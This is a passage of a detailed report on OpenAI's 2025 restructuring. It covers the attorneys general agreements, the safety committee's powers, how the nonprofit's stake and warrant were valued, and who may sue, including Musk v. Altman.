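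The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the two attorneys general "would not object" to the restructuring. Some other accounts overstated this. The headline of Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025) called California's decision an approval, and the Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) called Delaware's a settlement.

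Bonta agreed only not to oppose the restructuring, as long as what OpenAI had told him was complete and accurate. He did not approve it, which would have meant taking a position on whether it was lawful or good for the charity. The memorandum contains no finding that the restructuring would advance OpenAI's mission.

The memorandum between OpenAI and California works more like a contract than a court order. If OpenAI breaks it, California must take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco under paragraph 24 and prove its case there. With a court order, a judge would normally have heard evidence from both sides and given reasons, and anyone who disobeyed would have risked punishment for contempt. Neither party can end the memorandum without the other's written consent.

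Paragraph 23 of the agreement also preserves both parties' rights in any other transaction or lawsuit, so the state remains free to act on other matters, and Bonta has since done so. In October 2026 he subpoenaed OpenAI for information about cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The following month he sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, and no court has yet ruled on the claims.

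### Control of the company

Under paragraph 2, the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove the company's directors comes with its Class N shares.

Paragraph 7 requires the company to get the nonprofit's written approval before changing its public benefit mission or governance guidelines, selling the business or its material assets, or issuing more Class N shares. The company also needs approval to give any other class of shares a vote on the election of directors, with some exceptions for Class B shares, or to change its certificate or bylaws in ways that particularly harm the Class N holder. Without these limits, the company could dilute the nonprofit's power while leaving its right to appoint directors formally intact.

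The protection lasts only "so long as" the nonprofit holds the Class N shares, and its board may give them up. Giving them up isn't listed among the events that require notice to the attorney general, although it might count as a change of control, which does require notice. The nonprofit's directors would still have to justify the decision under their duty to the mission, but this safeguard is weakened because most of them also sit on the company's board.

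### Safety decisions and commercial decisions

Under paragraph 8, the company's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". OpenAI had to put this rule in the company's certificate of incorporation, so the directors cannot drop it by changing an internal policy.

Paragraphs 9 to 11 cover the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release or require lesser measures to reduce a risk. Its chair cannot be a director of the company but may attend all the company's board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly receive. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.

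To see how the two duties differ, suppose the company's directors have to price a new model and decide whether to release it. In setting the price, they have to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of customers and other affected people, and the mission. They could choose a high price because it would be profitable, even if a lower one would spread the benefits more widely, provided they had properly considered the lower price.

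If tests showed that the model could help an amateur break into hospital computers, whether to release it would be a safety and security question, so the directors would be allowed to consider only the mission. Lost revenue or a promise to investors about the launch date would not be a legitimate reason to release it. The directors could still argue that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead, because that concerns the mission. The committee could reject this argument and stop the release.

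Many real decisions would be harder to classify. If the company sold the model to security firms at a higher price and with fewer restrictions, the decision would be both commercial and about safety, and Paragraph 8 has no test for separating the two. But it applies the stricter duty to everything the committee decides, so the committee could probably bring a doubtful case under that duty by taking it up. Much would then depend on whether its members want to use their power.

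Paragraph 11 also names the release of models as something the committee can halt, but does not mention training or internal testing. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", and its general power to require mitigation measures might well extend to training and internal testing. Clearer wording would have settled the question, which matters because a model can cause harm before its release.

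### Reports, meetings and advance notice

Paragraph 17 of the memorandum requires the company to publish an annual report on its mission. No standard governs what the report must contain, and nobody outside the company has to check it. The public gets no other regular disclosure under the memorandum.

Under paragraph 18, members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must agree on an agenda with the office beforehand and provide timely information about its operations. The paragraph doesn't require either side to publish minutes or a summary.

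Under paragraph 19, the nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the company's mission;
- an amendment that ends the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its Class N rights;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

Paragraph 20 requires the nonprofit to supply all the material facts, and the state treats an incomplete notice as never received. This prevents OpenAI from sending a vague notice and letting the notice period run out. The attorney general can hire experts to review the transaction and charge their reasonable costs to the nonprofit, even though the company may be the one that wants the change.

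These paragraphs give the attorney general advance notice of a proposed change but no power to veto it. If he objects, he has 21 days to persuade OpenAI to drop the change or to prepare a case against it. That is a short time for a complicated transaction, but much better than learning about it from the press, as Jennings did with the original plan.

### Delaware's conditions beside California's

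The Delaware and California attorneys general set nearly the same conditions. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions across the two sets, and its notes match most paragraphs in Delaware's to paragraphs in California's.

| Condition | California paragraph | Delaware paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit appoints the company's directors | 2 | 1 |
| Company has the same mission as the nonprofit | 3 | 2 |
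| Company publishes the OpenAI Charter and follows its principles | 4 | 3 |
| Only the mission counts on safety and security | 8 | 6 |
| Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit | 9 | 7 |
| Committee's chair stays off the company's board | 10 | 8 |
| Committee can halt releases | 11 | 9 |
| One more nonprofit director stays off the company's board, within a year | 14 | 12 |
| Majority of the company's directors are independent | 15 | 13 |
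| Public reports at least once a year | 17 | 15 |
| Regular meetings with the attorney general | 18 | 16 |
| 21 days' notice of major changes | 19 | 17 |
| Nonprofit pays for the state's experts | 20 | 18 |

The headquarters commitment does not appear among the conditions that Jennings announced, and she would have had no reason to ask for it.

The overlap helps both states. If OpenAI moved its headquarters or reincorporated elsewhere to avoid one attorney general, it would still have to deal with the other. If one attorney general loses interest or leaves office, the other can still enforce much the same terms.

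Delaware Public Media reported that OpenAI had to add two independent members to the Safety and Security Committee, one of them a safety expert, but the California memorandum requires less. Within a year, one nonprofit director besides the committee's chair must serve only on the nonprofit's board. That director doesn't have to join the committee or know anything about AI safety, and OpenAI could apparently comply by taking an existing director off the company's board.

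### What the public could read and what it could not

The two agreements and the attorneys general's announcements are public. Obsolete also obtained and published the company's certificate of incorporation, which contains the rule about safety decisions. Outsiders can use these documents to work out who appoints the directors, what duties they have and which changes the states will hear about in advance.

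The evidence behind the agreements is much harder to find. The documents OpenAI gave Bonta are not attached to the memorandum, which mentions the October notices only by date. Jennings named her financial adviser but gave none of its figures or reasoning in her announcement. The committee's powers come partly from a board resolution of 15 September 2024 that OpenAI has not released. The attorney general receives the contract that gives the committee its approval right, but the memorandum does not require OpenAI to publish it.

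The attorneys general did not themselves vouch for the information OpenAI gave them. In paragraph 28 of the memorandum, Bonta says he is "expressly and solely relying upon" OpenAI's information and representations. He adds that he is unaware of any facts to the contrary and reserves all his rights.

This clause probably does not show that Bonta's office simply took OpenAI's word for everything. Jennings had independent advisers, and the two offices coordinated their work. A lawyer for the state also has a good reason to write such a clause even after a careful investigation, because it lets Bonta argue that his promise not to object no longer holds if OpenAI misled the office.

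But the clause works only if the state later discovers the falsehood, and outsiders can't help much when they don't know what OpenAI told the state. According to the Economic Security Project, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta in 2026 to revisit the agreement because Musk's lawsuit had brought out new evidence. The coalition could not compare that evidence with OpenAI's original submissions. Only Bonta's office could, and it would have to be willing to reopen its own deal.

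Bonta now also accuses OpenAI of a "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" in his lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had been transparent about the incident and would keep sharing information with his office. The allegation concerns safety rather than the restructuring, so it doesn't show that anything OpenAI said in 2025 was false. Still, it is a good reason for the state to check what the company tells it at those quarterly meetings.

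### Judging the result

Not For Private Gain published the most detailed assessment in November 2025. It judged the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control and taken away nearly all of the attorneys general's oversight of the company. It also judged the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission", this time comparing it with the old structure, which had given the nonprofit full management control.

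The group considered the nonprofit's approval rights over safety decisions the most important gain. It was less impressed by the power to appoint and remove directors, because nearly the same people sit on both boards. Nonprofit directors deciding whether the company's board had neglected the mission would usually be judging their own work. If those directors are loyal mainly to the company, the group wrote, the nonprofit's control would be "effectively meaningless".

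OpenAI agreed to annual training for directors who serve on both boards, but under paragraph 21 the company's own chief compliance officer provides it, together with outside lawyers. The training may help conscientious directors recognize a conflict of interest, but it can't do much to remove one.

Not For Private Gain also warned that the nonprofit's warrant, which pays out only if the share price rises steeply, might bias the Safety and Security Committee toward releasing models quickly. This concern is reasonable even if the nonprofit got a fair price, because the same charity receives the reward and has the job of slowing the company down.

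The group had mixed views on oversight by the attorneys general. It thought their powers had narrowed, because they supervise nonprofits and the nonprofit now controls less of the business. But it thought they might do more in practice, because regular meetings had made their oversight routine and specific terms are easier to enforce than a general duty to the mission. The attorneys general could also step in if the nonprofit's directors kept company directors who undermined the mission, or if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

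The group proposed five signs that OpenAI was taking the structure seriously:

- directors on both boards keep their two roles separate;
- the nonprofit appoints a new, independent director with relevant expertise;
- it hires a qualified chief executive who is independent of the company;
- the Safety and Security Committee gets full-time staff and expert consultants;
- OpenAI tells the public more, including the committee's written powers.

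The assessment also urged the attorneys general not to rely only on OpenAI's word, and suggested that they ask for records written at the time of each important safety decision. This is probably its most useful suggestion, because without such records an official would find it very difficult to prove that directors had considered shareholders' interests when they were supposed to consider only the mission.

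Critics interviewed for CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* focused on the nonprofit's independence. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford professor of law and business, saw a "pretty active role" for the safety committee, but thought its value would depend on who its members were, how active they were and their relationship to OpenAI. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, wanted a truly independent body.

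Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation objected that the same people could serve on both boards and feared that other startups would copy the arrangement to avoid taxes. Orson Aguilar, who directs the nonprofit LatinoProsperity, argued that the for-profit company still influenced the nonprofit meant to oversee it. Bell and Aguilar belong to EyesOnOpenAI, which had wanted OpenAI's assets moved to an independent charity, so they were unlikely to welcome any deal that left the nonprofit attached to the company. But the objection to overlapping boards is hard to answer, and people who were not committed to moving the assets also raised it.

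The requirement for independent directors does not solve this problem, because the company's board judges its own compliance. Obsolete noted that Altman is an employee and that three other directors ran businesses that buy from OpenAI or could benefit from its growth. By that count, only half of the board was plausibly independent at the time of the deal, but the memorandum requires a majority.

The two attorneys general gave a more favorable account. Bonta announced he had secured concessions on charitable assets, safety and OpenAI's presence in California. Jennings described "a long and intensive negotiation" and emphasized that safety and security would come first. When Delaware Public Media asked what would happen if OpenAI broke its commitments, she said she was "not shy" and would sue if she had to.

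Obsolete argues that the attorneys general should have gone to court in the first place. It reports that legal experts repeatedly said the law allowed the restructuring only if OpenAI could show it would advance the mission. On this view, two elected officials avoided a fight with a powerful company for political reasons. The passages about jobs and tax revenue in the California memorandum lend this some support, as does the absence of any finding about the mission.

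A lawsuit to block the restructuring would have been risky. OpenAI was ready to dispute California Attorney General Rob Bonta's authority, no statute directly covered the deal, and a defeat could have left the nonprofit with whatever terms the company chose to offer. A court that blocked the deal would have preserved the old structure, which was better for the mission on paper, but it probably would not have ordered quarterly meetings, annual public reports or a safety committee with a chair from outside the company's board. The attorneys general had good reason to negotiate these terms, but much less reason to keep so much of the evidence behind them private after the deal closed.

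## What the charity received and how it was valued

In the 2025 restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit exchanged its claim on any extremely large profits for ordinary shares and a warrant. The attorneys general accepted this exchange in their review, but they published almost none of the figures behind it. Outsiders can check some of the arithmetic, but whether the charity got a fair deal probably depends on the part they can't check.

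### Why a charity must receive fair value

A charity may sell its property to private owners, but it may not give it to them. Suppose a charity sells a building worth $10 million to a developer for $6 million. The developer gains $4 million, and the people the charity serves lose it. The same applies if the charity swaps the building for shares, except that someone has to value the shares as well as the building.

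Tax exemption strengthens the case, because taxpayers in effect helped the charity build its assets. When OpenAI applied for exemption in 2016, it told the Internal Revenue Service that it would make its research freely available and did not plan to develop commercial products or enter joint ventures with for-profit organizations, according to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance*. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, thought the later change of plan was acceptable because OpenAI had reported it on its annual tax returns. But CalMatters found experts and advocates who thought the October 2025 deal could revive worries about misuse of charitable tax exemptions. A change of plan is much easier to justify than letting private investors keep value that the charity built up while it was exempt.

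OpenAI's nonprofit had three kinds of rights at stake: control of the business, profits above the investors' caps, and a say over the technology. It kept some control through its power to appoint the company's directors and stop unsafe releases. It lost all rights to profits above the caps and received stock instead.

OpenAI no longer promises that the nonprofit will govern AGI. In return, paragraph 13 of the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) obliges the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, whatever research, models, intellectual property and staff it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what it needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The company can't end the arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent.

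These terms are generous for a charity that wants to use AI in, for example, medical research, but they are not a substitute for governing the technology. Any access to research and intellectual property must also preserve its value, so the nonprofit probably could not use paragraph 13 to give an advanced model away to the public.

### How the profit caps worked

Under the structure OpenAI set up in 2019, each investor could earn only up to a limit, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. For example, a hypothetical investor who put in $10 million with a cap of 20 times the investment could earn up to $200 million. If the investor's share of the profits came to $150 million, the investor would keep all of it. If the share came to $1 billion, the investor would keep $200 million and the nonprofit would get the other $800 million.

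With ordinary stock and no cap, the investor keeps the full $1 billion. The nonprofit has only its own shares, which pay something even when profits are modest but can't give it most of an enormous gain.

The same trade-off applies to the whole company. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the caps limit total payouts to investors and employees to $2 trillion. Suppose also that the nonprofit had an ordinary 2% stake, the figure Not For Private Gain took from 2023 reporting, and that investors and employees held the rest. The nonprofit's income would then depend on how much OpenAI paid out over its lifetime.

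| Total payout | Nonprofit's income under the caps | Nonprofit's income with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2.7 trillion | $700 billion | $702 billion |
| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

At a total payout of $1 trillion, nobody has reached a cap, so the nonprofit gets only its 2%. At $10 trillion, the investors and employees are capped at $2 trillion and the nonprofit gets the rest. The two arrangements are worth the same when the total payout V minus the combined cap C equals 0.26V, which happens when V is about 1.35 times C.

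The new arrangement is therefore much better for the charity if OpenAI becomes a normal successful company, and much worse if OpenAI earns the kind of sums its leaders have talked about. If the only possible outcomes were the $1 trillion and $10 trillion rows, the old rights would be worth more on average once the larger outcome had more than about a 4% chance. This estimate ignores the warrant, taxes and the wait for the money, and different caps would change the threshold. Two honest analysts could still disagree about the deal's value by hundreds of billions of dollars if they gave the larger outcome different probabilities.

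OpenAI's best argument for the exchange is that the nonprofit can get money sooner. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". It can sell some of its shares early, whereas under the caps it might have had to wait until investors had earned very large returns. Money for research on AI's risks could then have come too late to help.

That is a real advantage, though one can question how much the charity should have given up for it. The blogger thezvi argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion, along with highly valuable control rights, and gave up much of both. The claim about profit interests is plausible if one expects enormous returns, but wrong if OpenAI's profits never reach the caps.

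Not For Private Gain sensibly proposed comparing the value of the new stake and warrant with the expected value of the old stake and the profits above the caps, using the financial projections OpenAI had given its investors. The group would be pleased if the two roughly matched, but thought this unlikely. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because it requires the projections and the terms of the caps.

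### The 26% stake

OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion when the deal closed, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. According to Not For Private Gain, press reports in January 2025 had put the nonprofit's expected stake at only about $30 billion. That would have been about 19% of the company at its most recent valuation of $157 billion, or 9% at the $340 billion valuation it was seeking from investors.

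The percentages are a better guide than the dollar figures because OpenAI's value rose so much during 2025. The nonprofit ended up with a clearly larger share than was under discussion in January. The attorneys general may deserve some credit for this, although the public record doesn't show who proposed 26% or why.

OpenAI was valued at $852 billion by March 2026, including the money from its latest funding round, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. OpenAI raised $122 billion in that round, according to figures in Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*. When a company sells new shares, the percentage held by anyone who doesn't buy any shrinks, so the Foundation's stake can't be valued at 26% of $852 billion, or $222 billion.

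If all of the $122 billion bought new shares, the existing shares were worth $730 billion. The Foundation's 26% of those shares would be worth about $190 billion, or roughly 22% of the company after the investment. This assumes that the Foundation neither bought nor sold shares and that OpenAI issued no others after October 2025. The second assumption is doubtful because technology companies regularly use stock to pay staff and make acquisitions, so the true percentage may well be lower.

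The Foundation's tax filing gives a more official figure of $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation started the year with about $14 million on hand. If its stake was still 26%, the equity figure implies that the company was worth about $539 billion.

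These sums make the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, but nearly all of that wealth is unrealized. In 2025 the Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants. If OpenAI's share price fell, the Foundation would lose wealth before it had spent much of it. The nonprofit also ran this risk under the old structure.

### The warrant

The Foundation's warrant partly replaces the profits above the caps, since it pays only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold. How much it replaces depends on the number of shares and the exact price, and OpenAI has described the number of shares only as "significant additional equity".

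According to OpenAI, the warrant sets a price, and the Foundation receives more equity the further the share price is above it when the warrant expires after 15 years. Suppose a share costs $100 today, the set price is $1,000, and the warrant covers 100 million shares. If the share price is $900 at expiry, the Foundation gets nothing. If it is $1,250, each share in the warrant is worth $250 more than the set price, for a total gain of $25 billion, paid as 20 million shares. At $2,000, the gain is $100 billion, or 50 million shares.

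The condition applies to the price of a share, which can rise more slowly than the value of the company. On the assumptions used above for March 2026, OpenAI's valuation had risen by 70% since October but its share price by only 46%, because part of the new valuation was the new investors' cash. A tenfold rise in the share price from October would mean a company worth $5 trillion with the October number of shares, or about $5.8 trillion with the number after the March round. Every further sale of new shares raises the figure.

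It is also unclear when the share price has to meet the target. OpenAI refers to the price "at expiration", while Not For Private Gain describes the warrant as paying out if the price rises tenfold at any point over the next 15 years. If the price rose twelvefold by the ninth year and then fell to eight times its starting level by expiration, the Foundation would get nothing under OpenAI's wording. The contract presumably settles the question, but OpenAI hasn't released it.

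The $26.8 billion in the tax filing presumably refers to the warrant. It could be the year-end price of the shares the warrant covers, which would then be about 5% of the company. If it is instead an estimate of what the warrant itself is worth, the warrant could cover a much larger part of the company, because a warrant that pays only after a tenfold rise is worth far less than the shares it covers. Judging whether the warrant makes up for the caps requires knowing which of the two the filing reports.

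OpenAI's accounts don't resolve this either. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports that they included a $41.55 billion loss in 2025 from changes in the value of convertible interests and a warrant liability. That figure combines the two items and doesn't show who holds the warrants. It does suggest that OpenAI has had to value warrants for its own books, so the company could publish its estimate for the Foundation's with little extra work.

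OpenAI itself received a warrant that same month, from the chipmaker AMD. AMD's *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2025) covers up to 160 million shares at one cent each. AMD, a listed company, filed the document with the SEC, so anyone can read it. AMD's shareholders therefore know more about what the company promised OpenAI than the public knows about OpenAI's promises to its own charity.

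### Musk's offer of $97.4 billion

OpenAI rejected Elon Musk's 2025 offer for the nonprofit's assets, the only public bid anyone has made for them. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation's stake was worth a third more than Musk had offered, so by that measure it did better than it would have by selling. It also kept the right to appoint the company's directors.

But the two amounts are prices for different things. Musk wanted control, and would also have acquired whatever claim the nonprofit had on future profits. Buyers usually pay extra for control because they can then change how a company is run. The $130 billion figure is 26% of what the company was worth to investors buying minority stakes with no power to choose the directors, so it doesn't include a price for control. That is reasonable for the appointment power, which the Foundation kept, but the figure also omits the value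 of the day-to-day management control it gave up.

Musk's figure isn't a neutral estimate either. He owned a competing lab and may have been willing to pay more to take over a rival, or he may have named a price he expected OpenAI to refuse. OpenAI's value also rose a good deal between the offer and the closing.

Under OpenAI's December 2024 proposal, the nonprofit would have lost both control and the profits above the caps, reportedly for a stake worth about $30 billion. Musk offered more than three times as much for roughly the same rights, which is fairly good evidence that $30 billion was too low. His offer is much weaker evidence about the October terms, under which the nonprofit kept some control.

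### What Microsoft received

Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% was worth about $135 billion, slightly more than the Foundation's. The remaining 47% went to other investors and current and former employees. Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's technology, which are not recorded in any list of shareholders.

Under the terms the two companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if OpenAI builds AGI before then, as Fortune reported. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research ends in 2030, or sooner if an independent panel of experts verifies that OpenAI has built AGI. OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft in turn gave up its exclusive cloud rights and lifted restrictions on OpenAI's ability to raise capital.

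If the panel verified AGI in 2028, Microsoft would lose access to the research behind it but could keep selling products based on the AGI for another four years. Microsoft's earlier rights did not cover AGI.

A clear advantage of the panel is that OpenAI can't cut off Microsoft's research access just by announcing that it has built AGI, which it might have a commercial motive to do. But a lot of money will depend on the panel's answer, so the public has an interest in who its members are, what evidence they see and whether they publish their reasons.

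This agreement makes the exchange harder to value from the charity's side. Microsoft gained rights over AGI that OpenAI had once reserved for the nonprofit to govern, while most of what Microsoft gave up benefited OpenAI's for-profit company. The Foundation shares in those benefits only as a stockholder, so about three-quarters of them go to other stockholders. A full valuation would have included a price for the AGI exclusion, or a reason for giving it none. If the advisers did this, nobody has published the result.

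### Who checked the valuation

Companies often support a large deal with a fairness opinion, a letter from a financial adviser on whether the price is fair to one of the parties "from a financial point of view". The adviser estimates a range of values for what that party gives up and what it receives, then checks whether the terms are reasonable given those ranges. The adviser doesn't have to find that the price was the best available, or that the deal was a good idea. The opinion depends heavily on the forecasts the adviser uses, which often come from the company that wants the deal.

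The California memorandum uses similar language in paragraph 22, where Bonta's promise not to object relies on the recapitalization being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The "or" makes this condition slightly looser than fairness alone. The condition also doesn't consider the mission, so the deal could meet it even if the nonprofit had sold something it should never have sold.

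Several sets of advisers seem to have looked at the question. OpenAI wrote that independent financial advisers had advised the nonprofit's board, which then approved the terms unanimously. The Delaware Department of Justice hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as its financial adviser. The California memorandum refers to Bonta's advisers but doesn't name them. Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's announcement mentions a formal fairness opinion, although one may exist.

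Moelis was probably the most useful check, because it worked for an official who represented the nonprofit's beneficiaries, while OpenAI wanted the deal to go through. But Moelis would still have had to choose a probability for outcomes that no company has ever achieved. The range of plausible values in the table above is so wide that an adviser could find many different terms fair.

To check the advisers' work, an outsider would need at least:

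- the caps that applied to each group of investors and employees, and how much they had already received;
- the profit forecasts, with the probability the advisers gave to very large returns;
- the number of shares in the warrant and the price at which it starts to pay;
- the value, if any, that the advisers placed on management control and the AGI exclusion.

OpenAI has a reasonable commercial argument for keeping its forecasts private, at least for a few years. Its argument for keeping the caps private is much weaker, because they no longer apply and competitors could learn little from them. Releasing the caps and the warrant would let people work out how successful OpenAI has to be before the exchange leaves the charity worse off, though it would not settle the debate.

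Even a complete set of figures would not show whether OpenAI's product is serving humanity as its makers envisioned. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University who specializes in nonprofits, said in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) that people tend to focus on whether the wealth serves a charitable purpose, but he considered the question about the product equally important.

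### The comparison with health insurers

Some critics want OpenAI treated like Blue Cross of California, which ended up giving stock to two new foundations. OpenAI's lawyers distinguished the earlier cases on the ground that California has a special procedure for nonprofits that run health facilities, which begins at section 5914 of its Corporations Code. OpenAI (2025) told Bonta that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations.

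The comparison with insurers is stronger on valuation than on what should happen to the assets. A charity that gives up part of a business needs a fair price whether the business sells insurance or AI, and the lawyers' point about health facilities does not change that. But after an insurer converts, a separate foundation can do its charitable work well without controlling the insurer, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit would be much less able to pursue its mission without power over the company.

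Separation, however, would have removed the conflict between the Foundation's wealth and its job of slowing the company down when necessary. The Foundation could still reduce that conflict by selling some of its ordinary shares. It would keep its right to appoint directors, which comes from its separate Class N shares.

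## What courts can examine and who may sue

A lawsuit could reveal many of the figures that OpenAI has kept private about its exchange with the charity. In discovery, each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, and a company can't withhold a relevant document just because it is embarrassing. But a court will only hear a plaintiff who has standing, the legal right to bring that particular claim, and very few people have standing to sue over a charity's property.

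### Who may sue over a charity's assets

Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code lists who may sue over a breach of charitable trust, the misuse of property held for a charitable purpose. The attorney general, the nonprofit itself, and any of its directors, officers or members may sue. A person with a legal interest in the assets may also sue, such as a donor who gave land on condition that it return to the family if the charity stopped using it. Anyone else needs relator status, the attorney general's permission to bring the case on the state's behalf.

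It is less certain whether donors who attached no such condition can sue. Under the traditional American rule, a donor who gives up property also gives up any right to sue over its use. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, took that view in 1959 but later said that the person who set up a charitable trust can enforce it. A donor to a nonprofit corporation would therefore need to show that the gift created a trust.

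Courts sometimes also let people sue if they have a "special interest" in a charity, meaning a stake that the general public doesn't share. Residents of a home run by a charity might qualify if the charity planned to sell the building. This doesn't help with OpenAI because its intended beneficiaries are all of humanity, so nobody has a greater stake than anyone else. The signatories of the August 2025 letter could call themselves legal beneficiaries of the mission, but that did not give them a right to sue.

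There are sensible reasons to bar the public from suing. Otherwise, a charity might have to spend donated money defending itself against people who merely disagreed with its choices, and different plaintiffs could ask for opposite things. The rule works well when the attorney general is willing to act, but badly once the attorney general has struck a deal, because people who think the deal was a mistake have no way to challenge it. They can't enforce the California memorandum either, because only the state can do that.

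A single dissenting director of the nonprofit could have sued without anyone's permission. But the board approved the 2025 terms unanimously, so none of its members was likely to sue.

### What stockholders in a public benefit corporation can do

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their stockholders, unlike the public, can sue under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law if the directors breach their balancing duty. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. At a listed company, they need only 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

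At the $852 billion valuation of March 2026, 2% of OpenAI was worth about $17 billion. Only the Foundation, Microsoft and perhaps a few other large investors could hold that much without organizing a group. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, about 24,100 shares, worth about $2 million, would be enough. A pension fund or a group of fairly wealthy individuals could hold that many, so the listing made it much easier to sue over the balancing duty. Winning would still be difficult, since the law accepts almost any informed and disinterested decision.

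It is unclear whether the 2% threshold would apply to a suit over OpenAI's special rule on safety and security, because a plaintiff could argue that the rule has nothing to do with balancing. No court seems to have considered the question.

A stockholder who wants documents rather than a judgment can use section 220, no matter how few shares they own. The stockholder sends the company a written demand under oath, stating what records they want and why. The reason must relate to their interest as a stockholder. Someone who suspects wrongdoing has to show some credible basis for the suspicion but doesn't have to prove the wrongdoing. If the company refuses or doesn't reply within five business days, the stockholder can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order an inspection.

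Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025. A stockholder can now generally get the certificate and bylaws, board minutes, the materials directors received before a decision, recent annual financial statements, and the questionnaires directors fill in about their independence. Emails and private messages are now much harder to get. The questionnaires could be particularly useful at OpenAI, given the doubts about its directors' independence.

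Records that a stockholder gets this way do not automatically become public, because the company can insist on confidentiality. Outsiders usually learn about them only if the stockholder later sues and quotes them in a complaint. Private companies often ask employees who receive stock to waive their inspection rights. At Anthropic, anyone who has bought a share since November 2026 can at least make a demand. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so a SpaceX stockholder who wants to know about xAI can't use either section.

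### Musk v. Altman before the trial

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor who left OpenAI's board in 2018, made the only major attempt to have a court examine its restructuring. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then filed a new case in federal court on 5 August. By November he had added Microsoft as a defendant, and his company xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, had joined him as plaintiffs. The three made 26 claims and also named Attorney General Rob Bonta as a defendant because he hadn't answered their request that he join as a plaintiff.

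The plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI from restructuring until the court decided the case. A judge grants one only if the plaintiffs are likely to win, or at least raise serious questions, and would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused all four of their requests on 4 March 2025 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

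| What the plaintiffs wanted to stop | Why the judge refused |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pressing its investors not to fund competitors | Musk had no standing, and xAI had too little evidence |
| People with Microsoft ties sitting on OpenAI's board | No standing, because both people had already left |
| OpenAI converting to a for-profit or transferring its assets | It was uncertain whether a charitable trust existed |
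| Deals in which a defendant had a financial interest | No standing, because Musk and Zilis were no longer members |

The third request mattered most. Musk had given more than $44 million by the judge's figures, but he had signed no gift agreement and relied on emails instead. In one from September 2017, he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to staying a nonprofit, and Sam Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" But OpenAI had evidence that Musk had himself considered turning it into a for-profit. The judge called his chance of success a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

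She was more sympathetic on the issues that depended on that question. If a trust existed, she wrote, stopping a breach would be in the public interest, and using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion would cause irreparable harm. NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025) quotes Joe Grundfest of Stanford, who took her to mean that there "might well be a serious flaw" in OpenAI's plan.

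Commentators disagreed about whether Musk was denied a preliminary injunction because of standing. Lovely's *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* said the judge was unsure Musk had standing and would have considered an injunction justified if he clearly did. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the charity part of the ruling did not depend on standing. The ruling better supports the post, because the judge accepted in a footnote that Musk had standing as a donor for the purposes of the motion, citing the "modern trend". But standing and the merits of the charity claim overlap, as Fortune (2025) explained, because Musk's right to sue depended on his donations having created a trust. If they hadn't, he would have lost on both.

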